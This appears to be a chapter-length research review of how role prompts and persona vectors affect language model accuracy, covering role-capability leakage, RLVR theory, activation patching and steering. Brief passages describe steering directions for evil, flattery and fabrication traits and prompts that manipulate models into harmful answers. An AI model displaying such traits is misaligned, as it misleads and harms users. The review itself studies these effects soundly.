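V is how much better machine 1 looks than machine 2 from the payouts so far, and U is how much more uncertain its average is. Φ turns the sum into a probability. A player with a large β₁ stays with the machine that looks better, while a player with a large β₂ tries the machine it knows less about. As the character's age rose from 2 to 20, β₁ increased and β₂ decreased. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, with children exploring more than adults.

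This is fairly good evidence that a role can change how well a model does a task, as well as how it writes. Vicuna wrote no reasoning at any age, so shorter reasoning can't explain the toddler roles' lower winnings. Some of the effect could come from the prompt making Vicuna choose more randomly, which would also reduce its winnings and β₁. More random choices would not explain the larger β₂, unless that weight was negative to begin with.

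Salewski and colleagues also compared expert roles on MMLU, an exam benchmark. For a question on high school computer science, the matching role was a "high school computer science expert". The rest were experts in other technical subjects or in fields such as the humanities. Roles from the question's field led to better answers than roles from outside it.

That comparison alone can't show that an expert role helps, because the outsider roles may have lowered the score. If the model scores 65% as the matching expert, 60% as an outsider and 70% with no role, both roles lowered the score, the expert role by less. When Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with a neutral control, roles from the matching field scored slightly higher than other roles, but no role did better than asking the question without one.

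In a third experiment, the model described a kind of bird or car in 45 words without naming it, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to sort photographs. Descriptions of birds worked better when the model played a bird expert than when it played a car expert. But descriptions of cars also worked better when it played a man than a woman, and descriptions of birds worked better when it played a white person than a black person. These last two gaps presumably reflect stereotypes in the training text, so a role can change a score for reasons unrelated to skill.

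### Personality instructions that cost accuracy

A weak character's low score is evidence of weakness only if an irrelevant role would have lowered the score less. Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a useful comparison in *More Than Just Style* (November 2026). They gave three small models instructions based on the Myers-Briggs test, a popular personality questionnaire. The Thinking instruction was to decide by objective logic and consistency, and the Feeling instruction was to decide by empathy and personal values. In both cases, the model was also instructed to apply the preference silently and keep to the required answer format.

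Neither instruction describes someone who is bad at science. Yet on 2,000 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, accuracy fell in all six conditions:

| Model | No instruction | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.3% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

The losses range from 0.85 to 5.65 percentage points, or from 17 to 113 questions. Chance could explain the smallest loss but not the largest. Even the instruction to be logical lowered the science score. The pattern was weaker on other tests. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, Qwen2.5 7B lost about 4 points with either instruction, while the other two models changed by less than a point.

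Liu and colleagues also trained the same preferences into the models' weights. None of the trained models lost more than 0.85 points on ARC-Easy, so a preference for empathy doesn't seem to be what harms a model's science. But the training changed the models' personalities less than the instructions did. Qwen2.5 7B chose the Feeling answer on 48% of the questionnaire items at first, 57% after training and 96% when instructed.

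Some of the lost points may come from the format of the answers, because the scoring program counted any reply it couldn't read as wrong. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3.2 3B with the trained Feeling preference scored 78.4% in one set of results and 13.1% in another. The two sets probably used different scoring rules, one accepting the right number anywhere in the reply and the other checking only the last number. Under what appears to be the stricter rule, adding the Thinking instruction raised the score from 13.1% to 55.6%, probably because the model followed the format more often.

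Asking a small model to play a child can lower its score by three or four points, but a sentence about empathy can lower it as much, so the drop is weak evidence that the model has taken on a child's abilities.

### A kindergartener who factors polynomials

In September 2026, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues tested reasoning models playing weak characters for their paper *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*. They collected 1,568 four-option exam questions, split equally among four levels: grades 3 to 5, grades 6 to 8, high school, and A-level, the British exams for 18-year-olds. The A-level questions cover accounting, chemistry, economics and physics. Despite the paper's title, the most advanced mathematics exam is Algebra II, not calculus.

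The six roles were a kindergartener, pupils in primary, middle and high school, a college student and a university teacher. The basic prompt was one sentence, such as "You are a kindergarten student." All the questions are too hard for a kindergartener, who should score about 25% by guessing. A primary school pupil who knew the easiest quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would score a little over 40%.

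| Model | No role | Average over the six roles | Questions above the role's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.6% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 85.9% | 85.3% | 81.1% |

The models did almost as well with a role as without one, and it hardly mattered which role they had. For each model, the standard deviation across the six roles was under one point. Accuracy was slightly lower on questions above the role's level, but those questions are also harder. Two larger Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, also scored about the same in every role. Sarapat and colleagues use the term "role-capability leakage" for a model showing abilities that its character should not have.

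One of their examples shows how this happens. As a kindergartener, Qwen3.5-4B had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. In its chain of thought, it noted that a child of that age can't understand such an expression and considered saying that it didn't know. It decided that failing to answer would be worse. It then tested x + 2, which is a factor if the expression equals zero at x = −2:

16 + 8 − 44 − 10 + 30 = 0

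After finding the answer, the model planned to sound like a child by avoiding words such as "polynomial", talking about a puzzle and perhaps mentioning a teacher. It began its reply with a cheerful hello and wrote that it was working on a "math puzzle".

Qwen treated the role as a request about tone and did the algebra before writing in the child's voice. So these models can adopt a weak character's voice without losing ability. The simulator framing can still explain this if the chosen character is an assistant pretending to be a child, much as a parent might while reading a story aloud. Qwen's chain of thought fits that explanation, since it discusses the kindergartener from the outside. But anyone who applied the framing literally before the test would have predicted a child's score. The result fits better with the possibility that a skill from post-training belongs to the model in general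 and is available to every character.

The evidence is less uniform for voice than for accuracy. An LLM judge rated how well each response matched the role's way of speaking, from 0 to 2. With the basic prompt, Qwen averaged 1.50, Gemma 1.39 and OLMo 1.22. OLMo's scores varied so much between roles that at least one of the six roles must have scored below 0.5. Sarapat and colleagues noticed that OLMo rarely mentioned its role while reasoning. It may therefore have solved some problems without playing the character at all, rather than playing a child and solving them anyway.

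Gemma and Qwen could also hold back when the prompt told them to. One version of the prompt told the models to answer "idk" to questions beyond their role. Accuracy on those questions fell to 37.2% for Gemma and 43.4% for Qwen. On questions within the role, Qwen still answered 92.0% correctly, while Gemma's accuracy dropped from 91.2% to 78.8%. OLMo did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy on the harder questions stayed at 80.2%.

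An "idk" counted as a wrong answer, so these lower scores show that Gemma and Qwen were declining to answer, not that either model had lost the ability. The role's name apparently wasn't enough to show the models where to stop.

Sarapat and colleagues wrote the first lines of OLMo's chain of thought to make it hold back. In those lines, the model stated its role and said it would not try questions beyond it. OLMo's accuracy on questions above its role's level fell to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions within the role also fell, from 88.1% to 51.1%. The model had become reluctant to answer in general, so it poorly imitated a pupil who knows some subjects and not others.

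Sarapat and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so they couldn't show that reasoning training caused the leakage. Older models seem to play weak characters more readily. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, on many tasks, the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models were more accurate when playing characters with more schooling. But those models also differ from the newer ones in age, data and developer, so reasoning training may not explain the difference.

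### Why training could make roles matter less

Training can leave a model with a tendency that a prompt does not fully remove. Liu and colleagues gave their models a choice between two machines, one of which had a shorter record of payouts. Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time before training and 31.3% after training towards Feeling. Adding the opposite instruction, Thinking, raised the trained model's rate to 66.3%, still 12 points below the untrained model's 78.6% with the same instruction.

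In 102 of 138 such comparisons, the shift caused by training kept its direction under an opposing instruction. The count of 102 is somewhat inflated because it includes cases in which the model's choices had not shifted.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, offer an explanation for accuracy in particular. They argue that RLVR, the training that rewards checkable answers, makes a model less sensitive to roles. Their account from April 2026 splits an answer into two parts:

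π(y | c) = π(s | c) · π(z | s, x)

Here π is the probability the model assigns, *x* is the question, and *c* is the full prompt, which is either the question alone or the question with a role. The whole answer is *y*, its style is *s*, and the reasoning that leads to the result is *z*. The role appears only in the first factor, so it can make a childish or professorial style more likely, but once the style is fixed, it has no further influence on the reasoning.

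A role can still affect accuracy under this model, because some styles lead to correct answers more often than others. Suppose a child's style succeeds on 20% of attempts at a problem and a teacher's on 60%. RLVR raises the probability of correct answers and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The number β sets the strength of that penalty. If training reaches the ideal solution, each correct answer gains a factor of e^(1/β) over each wrong one, and a success rate of μ becomes:

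accuracy = e^(1/β) μ / (e^(1/β) μ + 1 − μ)

With e^(1/β) = 20, the two styles improve as follows:

- child: 20 × 0.2 / (20 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4 / 4.8, or about 83%;
- teacher: 20 × 0.6 / (20 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 12 / 12.4, or about 97%.

Before training, the model was a third as accurate when it answered in the child's style as in the teacher's. After training, it was 86% as accurate, so choosing the wrong style reduced accuracy much less.

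Training also makes the better style more common. Each style's probability is multiplied by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ, which is 4.8 for the child and 12.4 for the teacher. If the two were equally likely at first, the child's share falls to 28% and the teacher's rises to 72%. Oh and colleagues therefore describe RLVR as a filter on styles. In this example, though, the shift between styles adds little accuracy. Overall accuracy rises from 40% to 93%, and it would have reached 90% if the styles had stayed equally common.

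Whether RLVR can add new ability is disputed, but in this model it can only make existing solutions more frequent, as Yue and colleagues concluded from their experiments. If a style never reaches the right answer, μ is 0, and the accuracy after training is still 0.

Oh and colleagues present the split between style and reasoning as a simplification and acknowledge that the two are more entangled in real models. Their formula also assumes that a role affects reasoning only through style, so it can't serve as evidence for that idea. They derive the guarantee that RLVR narrows the gap between roles only for training with roles in the prompt, whereas ordinary RLVR uses plain questions. After ordinary RLVR, a role might bring out a style that hardly ever appeared in training, and there would be no guarantee that the gap had narrowed for that role.

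### The theory against its own results

Oh and colleagues tested the theory by training one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several ways on the same arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Their own method, PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen role before each training problem, from a list of 25 that includes a chemist, a chef and Harry Potter. They then tested each trained model in 16 other roles on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. They measured stability by dividing a model's accuracy in its worst role by its accuracy in its best, so a model that scored the same in every role would get 1.

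| Training | Worst role | Best role | Average | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with roles mixed in | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

The published ratios are slightly lower than the worst scores divided by the best, perhaps because Oh and colleagues calculated a ratio for each run and then averaged the results.

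The paper presents ordinary RLVR as a key cause of stability, but it raised the ratio only from 0.619 to 0.675. In a separate comparison of released models, what appears to be the same Llama 3.1 8B has a ratio of 0.715 rather than 0.619, an unexplained difference larger than the gain from RLVR. On the easier programming problems in another test, ordinary RLVR lowered the ratio slightly, from 0.741 to 0.721.

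Mixing roles into the training had a much larger effect. It raised the worst score by 12.4 points over the starting model and the best score by only 2.6, while average accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantee covers only training with roles. The benefit also carried over to roles the model had not seen in training.

The ratio needs to be reported with average accuracy, because a model can become stable by losing the ability that some roles brought out. A model that got 5% of the problems right in every role would have a perfect ratio. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, raised the ratio to 0.805, almost as high as the new method did, but average accuracy fell by 8 points. The worst score barely changed, and the best fell from 46.0% to 37.2%.

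In one sample question, the models had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) while playing a kindergartener who had just learned their numbers. The starting model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers from 1 to 10, and asked if it could help with something else. After supervised fine-tuning, the model dropped the character and calculated √(36 + 81) = 3√13. So part of the starting model's low worst score may come from refusals in character, like those of Claude Opus 4.8 when it played a librarian. Training on maths solutions can stop such refusals without making the model any better at geometry.

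The same change can occur without RLVR. Oh and colleagues also trained the Llama model on solutions written by larger models. The ratio rose to 0.764 with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and to 0.720 with Llama 3.1 70B. Both ratios are higher than with ordinary RLVR, at nearly the same average accuracy, although Llama 3.1 70B was not itself trained with RLVR. With Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, the ratio was 0.656.

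The controlled experiment was also far smaller than the training of a commercial reasoning model. The RLVR runs went through the arithmetic problems once and limited each solution to 512 tokens, whereas the models in the kindergartener test often wrote thousands. Larger-scale training might reduce sensitivity to roles much more, but this experiment can't establish that.

Oh and colleagues expected ordinary RLVR to make a model worse at staying in character, and there are signs that it does. Two LLM judges scored how consistently each model kept its assigned identity. The average score fell slightly after ordinary RLVR, from 3.19 to 3.06, but rose to 3.41 when the training included roles. The model trained with roles was both the most consistent in character and the most accurate with its worst role, which is further evidence that a model can speak in a character's voice without taking on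 the character's limits.

### Comparing families of models

The other evidence for the effect of RLVR comes from released models. On MATH500, the worst-to-best ratios ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 for five Qwen3 models, 0.50 to 0.93 for three Llama models, and 0.50 to 0.92 for four Gemma 3 models. Oh and colleagues link these differences to training, because Qwen3 relied on RLVR, Gemma 3 used a mixture of rewards, and Llama used no RLVR. They call the pattern a correlation and offer this explanation as a hypothesis.

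Several factors confound the comparison. Only the largest of the five Qwen3 models went through RLVR directly. The smaller ones learned from the outputs of larger models, yet the 4-billion-parameter model had the highest ratio of all. The families also differ in their data and in every other stage of training. Qwen models were less sensitive to some roles even before Qwen3, since the character's education made little consistent difference to any of the Qwen2.5 models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested.

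The ratio also depends on a model's accuracy. If a bad role lowers accuracy by 5 points, a model that scores 80% with its best role gets a ratio of 0.94, while one that scores 16% gets 0.69. This helps explain why the smallest Llama and Gemma models look so unstable, but not fully. The smallest Qwen3 model and Llama 3.1 8B both solved roughly 45% of the problems with most roles, yet the ratio was 0.88 for the Qwen3 model and 0.71 for the Llama model.

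Llama 3.3 70B is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that leakage comes from reasoning training. According to Oh and colleagues, it had no RLVR, and it isn't a reasoning model. It solved 71.8% of the problems as a maths expert, 72.6% as a master carpenter and 70.8% as a kindergartener. Only one role clearly lowered its accuracy, to 67.5%. That prompt described a "dumb and lazy" character who gives answers without much effort or detail, so the model may have been following the request for less effort. A large enough model can apparently keep its mathematical ability while playing a child, even without reasoning training.

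## What a role changes inside the network

When a model factors a polynomial while playing a kindergartener, the role might change only the wording of its reply, or it might also change how the model does the algebra but leave the answer the same. Scores can't distinguish the two cases, so some researchers have compared what models compute internally with and without a role.

### Reading and changing activations

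A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the model converts the final ones into probabilities for the next token. A role prompt changes the activations but not the model's weights, so any effect it has on an answer must come through the activations.

A linear probe estimates a property of a text from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations *h* from texts where the property is known, such as true and false statements, and fits weights *w*, one per activation value, so that the score, the weighted sum *w · h*, separates the two groups.

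Steering adds a property. The researcher often takes the average activations in texts that have the property, subtracts the average in texts that don't, and adds the resulting direction *v* while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If it is too large, the output turns into nonsense.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ slightly and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the copied activations carried the information that changed the answer. In ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero and measures how much worse the model does.

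A probe can show only that information is present. The other methods interfere with the calculation, so they can also show that something affects the answer.

### Student, resident and attending physician

*Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model reasons differently when prompted to act as a medical student, a resident or an attending physician. The prompts gave each role a professional background and some guidance on how to behave. The test used 6,539 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (American licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and the medical parts of MMLU.

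They first compared accuracy in six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy with the doctor roles was almost the same as with a plain request for the best answer or with an irrelevant sentence. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.4% and 89.8% in the same roles.

They then used ablation on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each role, they found the four layers whose activations differed most from the activations with no role, and switched off the 5% of units in each layer that had changed most. If the student and resident roles used separate parts of the network for reasoning, switching off the student role's units should have hurt the model's reasoning more in the student role than in the resident role.

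When the units for the role being played were switched off, the largest of the three models lost 6.0 points on MedQA as a medical student, 5.1 as a resident and 4.6 as a Chinese doctor. The differences between roles were not significant. Switching off one role's units while the model played another had nearly the same effect.

Liang and colleagues also compared the activations of the 14-billion-parameter model across seven levels of seniority, including the attending physician. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical structure, every pair of roles scored at least 0.96. The activations for different roles overlapped too much to form separate clusters.

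Liang and colleagues conclude that roles change a model's language without producing separate reasoning. Their tests of multiple-choice accuracy and activations found no sign of separate reasoning but didn't measure language, so the claim about style is an inference from finding little else. This claim resembles the simplified account behind PerMix-RLVR, in which a role affects reasoning only through style, but doesn't confirm it.

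The ablation test also has a weakness because it selects units by comparing their responses with and without a role prompt. Many of these units may respond to any long description of a doctor. If the student's and resident's units were mostly the same, swapping them would change little even if the two roles differed elsewhere in the network.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In a preliminary test with the same settings, switching off 5% of the units in four layers lowered MedQA accuracy by 46 points, about nine times the loss in the main experiment. Liang and colleagues don't name the model used in that test. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the MMLU questions fell by 75.7 points. Even a model that started at 100% would then score 24.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped giving readable answers, so the size of these losses is weak evidence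 about medical reasoning.

### Following one word through the layers

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) looked for where a role enters the model's calculation. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and changed one word in its system prompt, for example from "You are a good student" to "You are a bad student". The model answered about 14,000 MMLU questions by choosing a letter, without writing out any reasoning.

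The word rarely mattered. These are the results for the good and the bad student:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 6,834 |
| Both wrong | 6,691 |
| Only the good student right | 272 |
| Only the bad student right | 245 |

The good student scored 50.6% and the bad student 50.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. A more sensitive measure, the probability of the correct letter, showed a small but reliable difference between students with positive and negative descriptions, averaging 0.27 percentage points.

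For the patching, Poonia and Jain used only the questions that the first student got right and the second got wrong. They ran the model as the second student, copied in the output of one layer from the first student's run, and measured:

Δ = change in the correct letter's score − average change in the scores of all four letters

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Copying the output of the early MLPs had a large effect, and so did copying the output of attention in the middle layers. In the first layer, copying the MLP's output for the persona word alone worked almost as well as copying it for the whole text.

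Poonia and Jain therefore propose that the early MLPs turn the word "bad" into a richer description of the student, and that attention in the middle layers passes this description on to where the model chooses its answer. The pair "good" and "sharp", which mean nearly the same thing here, produced a much smaller effect than other pairs, as expected if the layers were processing meaning. Results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B also showed a large effect in two other places.

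This is good evidence about how a role's effect passes through the network, but not evidence that a better role improves reasoning. Because of how Poonia and Jain chose the questions, copying activations from the first run would tend to restore the right answer whichever student was used in that run. On the 245 questions that only the bad student got right, copying the bad student's activations would presumably correct the good student's mistakes.

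The result also complicates Liang and colleagues' interpretation of their layer measurements. They found that medical roles changed activations mostly in the early and middle layers and that the difference faded in deeper ones, and they took the fading as a sign that the core reasoning stayed the same. But in Poonia and Jain's experiment, early layers influenced the answer entirely through later ones. A difference that looks small when averaged over all tokens could still decide which letter the model chooses.

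### A chess network that estimates its players' skill

The clearest case of a network adjusting its ability to match whoever wrote the text it is continuing comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the records of 16 million online games. The models learned only by predicting the next character, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

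Knowing how good a chess player is helps predict their moves. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network with random weights, so the model had learned much of the information about skill during training.

He then took the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this skill direction should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Each version played 5,000 games from the normal starting position and another 5,000 after 20 random moves, all against Stockfish at its weakest setting. These are the win rates, with a draw counting as half a win:

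| Model and opening | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After the random opening, the skill direction multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like beginners' play, so the model then predicts a beginner's moves. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This is consistent with his explanation, but the probe had only two categories and had not been trained on such games, so it had to assign each game to one of the two even if neither fit.

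This is elicitation, since Karvonen did not train the model to play better. He took the direction from the model's own activations and added the same numbers in every position, so they couldn't have identified the best move in each one. The model had to find the moves with the chess it had already learned. It could play well, as it had won 69.6% of its games from the normal start. The random opening had signalled a weak player, and the added direction partly cancelled that signal.

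The recovery was incomplete, since 43.2% is still far below 69.6%. This may be because random openings lead to positions unlike those in the training games, and a signal about skill can't make up for that.

From the normal starting position, the larger model gained only 2.7 points when skill was added and lost almost 58 when it was subtracted. Part of the gain may come from Karvonen reporting the best of the settings he tried. He suggests that there was little room to improve because the model was already trained to predict players with an average rating of 1,690, probably above its own level.

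The simulator framing predicts both the large gain after a random opening and the small gain from the normal start. An assistant answering a plainly worded physics question is closer to the normal start than to the random opening. But the chess model had no post-training and Karvonen never gave it a role prompt, so his result shows that the mechanism can exist without showing that "You are a world-class physicist" works through it.

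### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for character traits in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The researchers found each direction by comparing activations when a model displayed the trait with activations when it did not. Adding the evil direction made the model write about unethical acts. The directions also became active before the model began its reply, so the researchers could use them to predict which trait it would display.

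Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three larger models represent whole characters: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed.

In all three models, roles differed most along a range from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant. The Assistant, the model's default character, was close to the reviewer and consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the Assistant minus the average over the other roles. Applying this axis to base models made them write more like consultants and therapists, which suggests that the Assistant draws on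 characters from pre-training, in line with the persona selection model.

Expert roles lie near the Assistant on the axis. Given a role such as researcher, debugger or lawyer, the models typically took it on while still describing themselves as an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo only when Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant. If a researcher is so close to the Assistant, asking a model to play one shouldn't change much, which fits the small effects of expert roles on exam scores. But the axis measures resemblance to the Assistant, so a character far from the Assistant isn't necessarily bad at mathematics.

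Neither project tested whether an expert character reasons more accurately. Anthropic used MMLU to check for side effects, and found that steering a trained model away from a bad trait could lower its score. Lu and colleagues also checked for side effects, using school mathematics and MMLU-Pro exam questions. They found that limiting how far a model could move from the Assistant cut harmful answers to manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering its scores on these tests.

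Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examine more directly what a model knows while playing someone else. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a truth probe on claims that were accepted at the time but are now known to be false, such as that an ether carries light. They report that Llama, when given a role prompt, identified itself as the character every time, but that what its activations represented as true changed little.

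The role did raise the probe's scores for false claims the character would have believed, relative to false claims he would have rejected. The network therefore seems to represent the character's beliefs without treating them as true. That would also let a model do algebra correctly while planning a kindergartener's reply. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such a probe might be detecting something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

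### Steering towards a scientist

If an expert role could bring out hidden ability, adding an expert's direction to the model's activations should raise test scores. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) tests this with 29 occupations, including mathematician, physicist and chemist, in seven models with up to 9 billion parameters. It reports gains in the matching subjects and concludes that changing the activations affects performance more than a role prompt does.

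The detailed results give less support to the idea that an expert role helps in its own field. In Qwen-7B, the one model with full published results, the mathematician direction raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to 30%. But 24% is about what guessing among four options would give, and the electronics technician direction produced the same gain. The physicist direction raised accuracy in natural science from 43% to 44%, and the psychologist direction did not raise it in psychology.

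Potertì and colleagues also chose each direction by testing many layers and token positions on the same questions they used to measure the gain, so part of the gain may be luck. Each direction came from the difference between requests that a person in that job might make and general requests. The chemist direction may therefore represent the subject of chemistry more than the character of a chemist.

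They checked what the helpful directions meant by adding each one while the model explained a meaningless symbol. Another language model judged that only 16% of the directions produced an explanation related to the intended role. Qwen-7B did as well in natural science without the physicist direction, but removing the statistician direction lowered its score in medicine from 62% to about 20%.

*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, to find the features that role prompts activate most strongly and often. Adding those features to the activations without using the prompt improved reasoning, in most cases about as much as the role prompt did. So the changes that a role prompt makes inside the network can affect accuracy. Some of those features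 might represent a teacher's habit of explaining each step, which a user could ask for without a role.

### Why a working direction may not explain a role prompt

A direction can represent a role without controlling it. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, November 2026) extracted directions for six occupational roles from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were nearly the same each time and could even distinguish a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law.

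A difference in method may explain why Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a separate representation for each role, while Liang and colleagues could hardly distinguish their doctor roles. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtracted the activations for the same question without a role, which removes most of what comes from the question. Liang and colleagues compared whole activations, where the question probably accounts for most of the content, so a small difference between roles would have been hard to see. Even with a separate representation for each role, a model could reason the same way in every role and use the representation only to choose words.

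Adding the directions raised the share of answers that a judge rated as coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by no more than 7.0 in Llama. In Qwen it at best matched an ordinary role prompt, and in Llama it scored about 20 points lower than one. These scores don't measure whether the answers were correct.

A direction that changes the model's behaviour isn't necessarily the one a role prompt uses. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier findings that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, and that an intervention can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Even if a physicist direction raised a score, the physicist prompt might affect the answer in some other way, or not at all.

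To test the link, a researcher would need a role prompt that reliably beats the neutral control. The researcher could then keep the prompt but remove the direction it adds, and see whether the gain disappears. Removing a random direction of the same size would show how much of the loss came from simply disturbing the network. The main difficulty is finding a current model with a large enough gain to study.

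These studies also require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems. Poonia and Jain's models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these activation studies had 70 billion. Lu and colleagues turned off reasoning in Qwen 3, and Liang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1. So no one yet knows how a scientist role affects the activations of a large model during a long chain of thought.
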